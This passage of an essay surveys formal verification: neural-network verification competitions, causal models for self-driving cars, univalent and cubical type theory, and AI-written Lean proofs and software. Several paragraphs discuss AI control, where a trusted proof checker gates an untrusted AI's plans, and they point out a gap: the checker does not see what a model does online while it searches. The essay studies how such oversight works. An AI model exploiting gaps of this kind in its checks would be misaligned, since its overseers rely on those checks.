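| Drone controller | 275 | the controller keeps a simulated drone stable within a given region |
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn | 13,000 | ten conditions on the advice, for given positions and speeds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | the label stays correct if each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range |
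| MetaRoom, which recognises indoor objects | 466,000–7.4 million | the label stays correct if the camera moves very slightly, for example by 0.01 mm |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | the label stays correct under small changes to between one pixel and all of them |

The largest network, VGGNet-16, has 10,000 times as many parameters as ACAS Xu, but the property checked is much narrower. ACAS Xu's conditions cover whole regions of the situations an aircraft might meet, while those for VGGNet-16 concern tiny changes to particular images. This is partly because correct image classification is hard to specify. As Bollig points out, anyone who could write down exactly when a picture shows a dog would probably not need a neural network. Researchers verify robustness instead because they can define it, but a network can be perfectly robust and still wrong, for example if it labels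 every picture "cat".

The tools also lack the safeguard that Mainzer values in proof assistants, a small kernel that rechecks every step. In 2025 the organisers marked five answers from the runner-up, NeuralSAT, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The 2026 runner-up, vibecheck, was built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. Kaulen and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that other software can check.

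Even a sound proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one that runs, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers round their results. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one kind of hardware but not on another. In response, Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for counterexamples, but acknowledged that borderline cases still depend on how a computer executes the network.

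This kind of proof is not yet possible for language models. The competition's vision transformers use the same basic architecture, but their proposers cut them down to two or three layers to make verification feasible. For text, the competition uses sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, for example to detect when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proof does not cover that model. According to *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), existing guarantees for full-scale models concern filters around a model, statistical behaviour over a range of prompts, or rules enforced while it runs. The paper contributes an exact method for one small step of the transformer's calculation. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) is closer to Mainzer's approach and looks for exact correspondences between types of transformer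 and well-understood abstract machines.

### A causal model of a car and the rules of the road

For self-driving cars, Mainzer proposes verifying a causal model of the car's behaviour instead of the neural network itself. A recorder would log how the car behaves, and a learning algorithm would build the model from the recordings. Experts would formalise the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, and a proof assistant would prove that the model implies the convention's rules. Mainzer also hopes that causal models will help settle who is responsible for an accident.

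A structural causal model calculates each variable from its direct causes and some random noise. Recordings alone do not always show which variable causes which. Let X be the danger from an obstacle and Y how hard the car brakes, each measured as a deviation from its average. Suppose that Y = X + N, where X and N are independent, normally distributed and have variance 1. The data would have the same distribution if Y caused X instead, with X = Y/2 + M, where Y and M are independent, normally distributed and have variances 2 and 1/2. No amount of recorded data on X and Y could therefore distinguish the two models.

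Mainzer gives a table, from a 2017 textbook by Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, of when data identify the causal structure. They do not identify it in general, or in linear models with normally distributed noise like this one, but they do if all the noise terms have equal variance, which here would favour the model in which danger causes braking, or if the effects are nonlinear and the noise is added to them. These results assume that the noise terms are independent, so an unrecorded common cause, such as glare that affects two sensors, can undermine them. Engineers can often learn more about the causal structure by experiment, for example by moving a simulated obstacle and watching whether the car brakes.

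Even if the causal structure were correct, the proof would show only that the model obeys the rules. The evidence that the car behaves like the model comes from a finite number of recordings. The car may behave differently from the model in a situation that was not recorded, and a software update may make the model obsolete. If engineers knew that the car's braking distance never differed from the model's by more than two metres, they could add two metres to every safety margin. But that limit would have to hold in all situations, and Mainzer says testing cannot establish that. This gap was smaller in the switch proof, because its structural machine came from the circuit's design.

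The traffic rules also have to be formalised. The Vienna Convention requires drivers to keep a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle in front in case it suddenly stops. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second, the driver behind takes one second to react, and both cars then brake at 8 metres per second squared, a gap of 30 metres is enough. If the car behind can only brake at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 49 metres. Formal rules must specify such assumptions and cover cases where rules conflict, such as when drivers can pass a broken-down lorry only by crossing a solid line.

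Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues did part of this for the German rules on overtaking in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017). They replaced vague terms with conditions on position, speed and acceleration, and used Isabelle to generate verified programs that check whether a recorded drive obeys the rules. This achieves less than Mainzer's plan because it guarantees nothing about future drives, but it does not depend on a learned model of the car. Another alternative is to verify the network together with a model of the vehicle's physics. According to Ladner and colleagues, the Munich tool CORA can analyse a network that must keep the car it controls at a safe distance for a given time.

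### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) develops a similar plan for AI in general. The plan has three parts: a world model that describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. In Mainzer's proposal, the causal model, the traffic rules and the proof assistant play these roles. The 2024 plan also allows weaker guarantees, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

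Like Mainzer, they start from the limits of testing, which are more serious for systems that may act in situations their developers never foresaw. A capable but untrusted AI could propose a plan along with a proof that the plan is safe, and a small trusted program could check the proof before the AI acts. Nobody would need to understand the whole network. The kernel of a proof assistant works on the same principle, but it checks proofs about theorems instead of actions. In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched the Safeguarded AI programme to build such gatekeepers.

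In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs give certainty about symbols, not about the physical world. A guarantee is only as good as the model of the world it relies on, and Dickson thinks that for the most worrying threats nobody can build a detailed enough model or measure the starting conditions accurately enough. For instance, proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require a reliable model of what it does in a human body.

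Supporters can reply that a model need not be exact if its assumptions are cautious. A model for keeping a safe distance between cars, for example, can assume that the vehicle in front will brake as hard as physically possible, without predicting what its driver will do. Cautious assumptions are harder to find for a chatbot that must not manipulate its users, and people do not agree on what counts as manipulation. If the model allows for every way a sentence might influence someone, the verifier will approve almost nothing.

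## The 2021 volume and the arrival of AI-written proofs

*Proof And Computation II* (2021, 424 pages) is closer to engineering than the first volume. The description in TUM's *Prof. Klaus Mainzer* lists three subjects that no chapter title in the 2018 volume mentions: univalent mathematics, point-free topology and "automated proofs in the automotive industry".

### Proofs about car orders and control systems

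The description gives no details of the car-industry proofs, but one established kind concerns the options that customers can order. A car maker keeps a database of rules about which options can be combined and which parts each order needs. *Formal methods for the validation of automotive product configuration data*, by Sinz, Kaiser and Küchlin, describes a tool called BIS that checks such a database for errors. BIS uses a satisfiability checker, a program that determines whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

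Suppose a tow bar requires a strong fan (T → F) and the sports package excludes that fan (S → ¬F). To find out whether a customer can order both options, the checker looks for truth values that make T, S and both rules true. There are none, because F would have to be true given T and false given S, so the order is impossible. If the brochure lists the combination, the database contains a mistake, and an explanation component helps staff find the rules responsible.

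The same method works for parts. If the parts list calls for one fan in every car with a tow bar and a different fan in every car with air conditioning, the checker searches for a valid order with both options. Any order it finds would send two fans to the same place on the assembly line. If it finds none, it has proved that no valid order has this fault. With 100 yes-or-no options there are about 10^30 combinations, far too many to test one by one. The proof is possible because the rules are already exact formulas, unlike the rules of the road. It covers orders and parts, not how the car drives.

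Control theory is closer to driving. The online school that Mainzer and colleagues ran in September 2021 included a talk on it by Grigory Devadze of TU Chemnitz, who presented computer-certified proofs and program extraction. A controller should bring a system back to its intended state after a disturbance. *Computer-assisted proofs for Lyapunov stability via Sums of Squares certificates* (Devadze, Magron and Streif, 2020) proves this property for systems described by polynomials and formalises the crucial steps in Minlog.

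The method needs a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that is zero at the intended state, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system moves. For example, let x and y change at the rates

x′ = y − x³ and y′ = −x − y³,

and let V = x² + y². Then V changes at the rate

2x(y − x³) + 2y(−x − y³) = −2x⁴ − 2y⁴.

The right-hand side is minus a sum of squares, since x⁴ = (x²)², so V falls until x and y are both 0. Finding a suitable V and squares can be hard, and engineers usually use numerical optimisation software to do it. Checking them takes only exact algebra, so nobody has to trust the software that found them, as with a proof checked by a proof assistant's kernel.

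In *Extraction of a computer-certified ODE solver*, Devadze, Flessing and Streif (2021) used Minlog to extract a program that predicts how a system will move from a given starting point. A theorem behind such a program has to include a limit on the error. For example, Euler's method, the simplest numerical way to solve differential equations, moves forward in small time steps of length h and treats the rate of change as constant during each step. For x′ = −x with x = 1 at the start, ten steps of 0.1 give 0.349 at time 1, while the exact value is about 0.368. The standard estimate for this equation limits the error at time 1 to 0.86h, so 86 steps are enough for an error below 0.01. A constructive proof that a suitable step size exists for every desired accuracy contains this calculation, and the extracted program can perform it.

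TU Chemnitz distributes conformlog, the group's framework for such proofs. It covers approximations of continuous functions in several variables and a stability theorem for systems that change in discrete steps. All of this starts from known equations, which a neural network trained on traffic recordings does not provide.

### The errors that worried Voevodsky

Univalent mathematics grew out of errors in papers by Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002. While lecturing in 1999 and 2000 on a paper he had written in 1993, he discovered that one of its key lemmas was wrong. Groups of mathematicians had studied and used the paper for years without noticing. Voevodsky repaired the argument with a weaker lemma. The main result of another paper, which he had written with Mikhail Kapranov, was false. Carlos Simpson published an argument in 1998 that it could not be true, but Voevodsky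 went on believing it until 2013. He described both errors in a 2014 essay, *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*.

In *proof paradigm*, the mathematician Emily Riehl discusses Voevodsky's explanation that experts seldom check a difficult argument in detail if they trust its author. Voevodsky concluded that computers should do the checking. According to SciLogs' *Voevodsky and Proof Assistants*, this remained his main aim, and he developed new foundations because he thought an effective proof assistant needed them.

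In his 2019 slides, Mainzer compares mathematics with modern industry as the sociologist Émile Durkheim described it, where production is so complex that nobody can survey the whole and everyone has to rely on other people's expertise. Mathematicians likewise build on theorems they have not checked, and Mainzer presents proof-checking software as a way to restore trust. *From Mathesis Universalis to Provability, Computability, and Constructivity* extends the idea to the algorithms that a digital society depends on. The comparison works well for programs with an exact specification. Many engineers lack one, while the theorems Voevodsky wanted to check were already precise.

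### Univalence and two ways of writing numbers

Mathematicians often treat two structures as the same if they differ only in how they are written down. *Homotopy Type Theory* (Geuvers and van der Weide, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with this practice using groups, which are sets with an operation that behaves somewhat like addition. Equal groups share every property, but if two groups are only isomorphic, meaning that their elements match up in a way that respects the operation, mathematicians using ordinary set theory have to show that the property they care about carries over.

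The two ways of building numbers that Wiesnet compared give a simpler example. Let U be the unary numbers and B the binary numbers, both starting from 0. A function f converts unary to binary and a function g converts back, with g(f(n)) = n and f(g(b)) = b. A pair of types with such conversions is equivalent, written U ≃ B. The univalence axiom is

(U = B) ≃ (U ≃ B),

and likewise for any other two types. In particular, every equivalence gives a proof that the two types are equal.

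Addition shows why this is useful. Unary addition follows two rules, m + 0 = m and m + (n + 1) = (m + n) + 1, which make it easy to prove by induction that m + n = n + m. But adding a million to a million this way takes a million steps, whereas binary addition, written ⊕ here, works through only 20 digits. A direct proof that b ⊕ c = c ⊕ b, however, has to cover every case of carrying a digit.

We can avoid most of that work by proving once that f(m + n) = f(m) ⊕ f(n). Univalence then makes the unary numbers with + equal to the binary numbers with ⊕, so any theorem about the first structure also holds for the second. For this one theorem the steps are short enough to write out:

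b ⊕ c = f(g(b)) ⊕ f(g(c)) = f(g(b) + g(c)) = f(g(c) + g(b)) = c ⊕ b.

With univalence, a programmer does not have to write a new chain for each further property. They can prove theorems about the simple version and run the fast one.

### How cubical type theory makes univalence compute

Voevodsky introduced univalence as an axiom, which was a problem for running proofs as programs. For example, using the proof of U = B to convert the unary number 3 should give the binary number 11, but an axiom has no instructions for computing anything, so the program stops without an answer.

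Cyril Cohen, Thierry Coquand, Simon Huber and Anders Mörtberg solved this problem in the mid-2010s with cubical type theory. In this theory, a proof that a equals b is a path from a to b. The path is a function p on an abstract interval from 0 to 1, with p(0) = a and p(1) = b. Running the path backwards proves that b equals a.

Paths also make it easy to prove that two functions are equal if they always give the same output, which is not provable in general in Martin-Löf's original theory. With the rules above, the functions n ↦ 0 + n and n ↦ n give the same results but follow different instructions. For each n, induction supplies a path h(n) from 0 + n to n. The expression

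λi. λn. h(n)(i)

is then a path between the functions themselves. At i = 0 it is the function n ↦ 0 + n, and at i = 1 it is n ↦ n.

To prove univalence, the theory adds a way to turn an equivalence between types into a path between them. The path from U to B has U at 0 and B at 1, and carrying a number along it means applying f, so the unary number 3 becomes binary 11. Univalence is now a theorem whose proof can be run as a program, and Huber showed that every complete expression for a natural number in cubical type theory computes to an actual number.

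In the 2021 volume, Coquand and Tosun's chapter *Formal Topology and Univalent Foundations* applies this to point-free topology, which studies spaces through their regions instead of their points. On the real line, for instance, the interval from 0 to 2 is covered by the intervals from 0 to 1.5 and from 1 to 2. The chapter defines covering by rules, so evidence for a cover is a tree of rule applications. Different trees can establish the same cover, and the definition should not distinguish between them.

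Treating different trees as equal only after building them causes a problem. We might know that each of infinitely many smaller regions has a tree without having a method for choosing one for each, and the usual solution is to assume an axiom of choice. Coquand and Tosun's definition treats all evidence for the same cover as equal from the start, so they do not need to choose. They checked the development in Cubical Agda, a version of Agda based on cubical type theory. Andreas Abel, who taught Agda at the first autumn school, is one of Cubical Agda's creators.

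### From Mainzer's recent lectures to AI-written proofs

Mainzer has since given AI a larger place at the autumn school. He and his colleagues scheduled three sessions in 2024 for his course *From Proof and Computation to AI*, on the logical, mathematical and philosophical foundations of the subject, and three more in 2025. He was also due to open the 2026 school, according to the European Academy of Sciences and Arts' *10th Autumn school "Proof and Computation"*.

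In his chapter *Grenzen der KI* ("Limits of AI"), Mainzer derives the technical limits of AI from the theoretical limits of digital computation. He acknowledges in the abstract that systems such as ChatGPT write convincing text, but says they lack logical and causal reasoning and understanding.

This judgement about logical reasoning is out of date. SciLogs' *The Mathematician's Essay* reports that early in 2026 an AI agent called Gauss formalised Maryna Viazovska's work on the densest packing of spheres in 8 dimensions, and then the harder 24-dimensional case in two weeks. Mathematicians already knew that those theorems were true. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November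 2026) reported that he had found it with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks, according to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

The theoretical limits Mainzer cites still hold. They rule out a machine that can settle every mathematical question, but they don't prevent a machine from settling a particular one, even a famous one. AI has now also made practical what Leibniz called the art of finding.

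Many AI-written proofs still come without a formal version. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check, leaving about 400 without it. Riehl, taking an editor's point of view, warns that AI-generated proofs all look good and that a single small mistake can make the conclusion false. Voevodsky had the same worry, but now there is far more text to check and no trusted author.

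Lean cannot use the foundations that Voevodsky developed for this purpose. A type with two members, yes and no, is equivalent to itself in two ways, since we can leave the members alone or swap them. Voevodsky's univalence axiom turns these into two different proofs that the type equals itself. Lean treats any two proofs of the same equation as equal, so adding univalence would produce a contradiction.

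### What people still have to check

A reader can trust the result without reading 17 million lines, but someone has to read the statement being proved. Mathlib, Lean's main library, contains a short definition of the Riemann hypothesis. It requires every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0 to have real part 1/2, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, and apart from s = 1. The zeta function ζ has no value at 1, but functions in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib assigns a value there by convention. A reader has to know this to judge the definition. If someone mistakenly restricted the statement to numbers with real part greater than 1, it would be true and easy to prove, because ζ has no zeros there. The kernel would accept the proof even though it had no bearing on the problem Riemann posed in 1859.

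Readers should also check a proof's assumptions. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and a gap marked with the command "sorry" shows up in that list. One of Lean's standard axioms is a principle of choice, from which the law of excluded middle follows.

In his slides on constructive operations research, Mainzer claims that only constructive proofs can guarantee trust and security. This is too strong for trust in a theorem, since a proof assistant's kernel checks each step of a classical proof as strictly as it checks a constructive one. However, a classical proof may not provide a program. Lean, for example, generally requires users to label a definition "noncomputable" if it uses the choice axiom to define an object.

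For the Riemann hypothesis the loss is small. Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that it is equivalent to the inequality

σ(n) ≤ H + e^H · ln H for every n ≥ 1,

where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n and H = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. For n = 6, the left side is 12 and the right side is about 12.83. The statement says that something holds for every n and does not promise any object, so there is nothing for a program to find.

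Theorems of the form "for every x there is a y with B(x, y)" are different because, if a computer can check B, even a classical proof guarantees that a simple program will succeed by trying y = 0, 1, 2 and so on until B holds. But the proof may not show how long that takes. Berger, Buchholz and Schwichtenberg address this in a 2002 paper, whose abstract appears in LMU Munich's *Publications of Helmut Schwichtenberg*. Logicians can convert any classical proof of this form into a constructive one if B contains no further "for all" or "there exists". The resulting program can easily be "a mess", so the three developed a refined method that yields more reasonable programs.

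The kernel can establish that an AI model's answer to a particular question is a correct proof, but this is evidence about that answer, not about the model. Verifying the model would mean proving something about its answers to every question in some range, and nobody has done that for Claude.

A kernel can still provide a general guarantee if it stands between the model and the user, like the gatekeepers of the Safeguarded AI programme. If the kernel is sound, no false theorem will reach the user, whatever M is like inside, though possibly no theorem will get through at all. The guarantee covers only the proofs, so if M can use the internet while it searches, the kernel does not check what M does there.

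### Proving AI-written software correct

The same division of labour works for software, where an AI can write both a program and a proof that the program meets its specification. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gives an example in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (February 2026). Kim Morrison, a mathematician who works on Lean, had Claude rewrite zlib, a widely used data compression library, as a Lean program. Claude also proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data.

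The cost of projects like the seL4 verification kept companies from using proof assistants, and an AI that writes the proofs removes much of that cost. Most AI-written code still comes with tests at best, and writing the specification remains difficult. The theorem about zlib, for example, does not require the compressed file to be smaller than the original, so a program that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy it.

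The zlib proof also covers only part of what runs on a computer. The researcher Kiran Gopinathan later tested the program on a large number of automatically generated inputs. The tests found no faults in the verified code, but they exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software every compiled Lean program relies on. They also exposed a fault in the unverified code that reads archive files.
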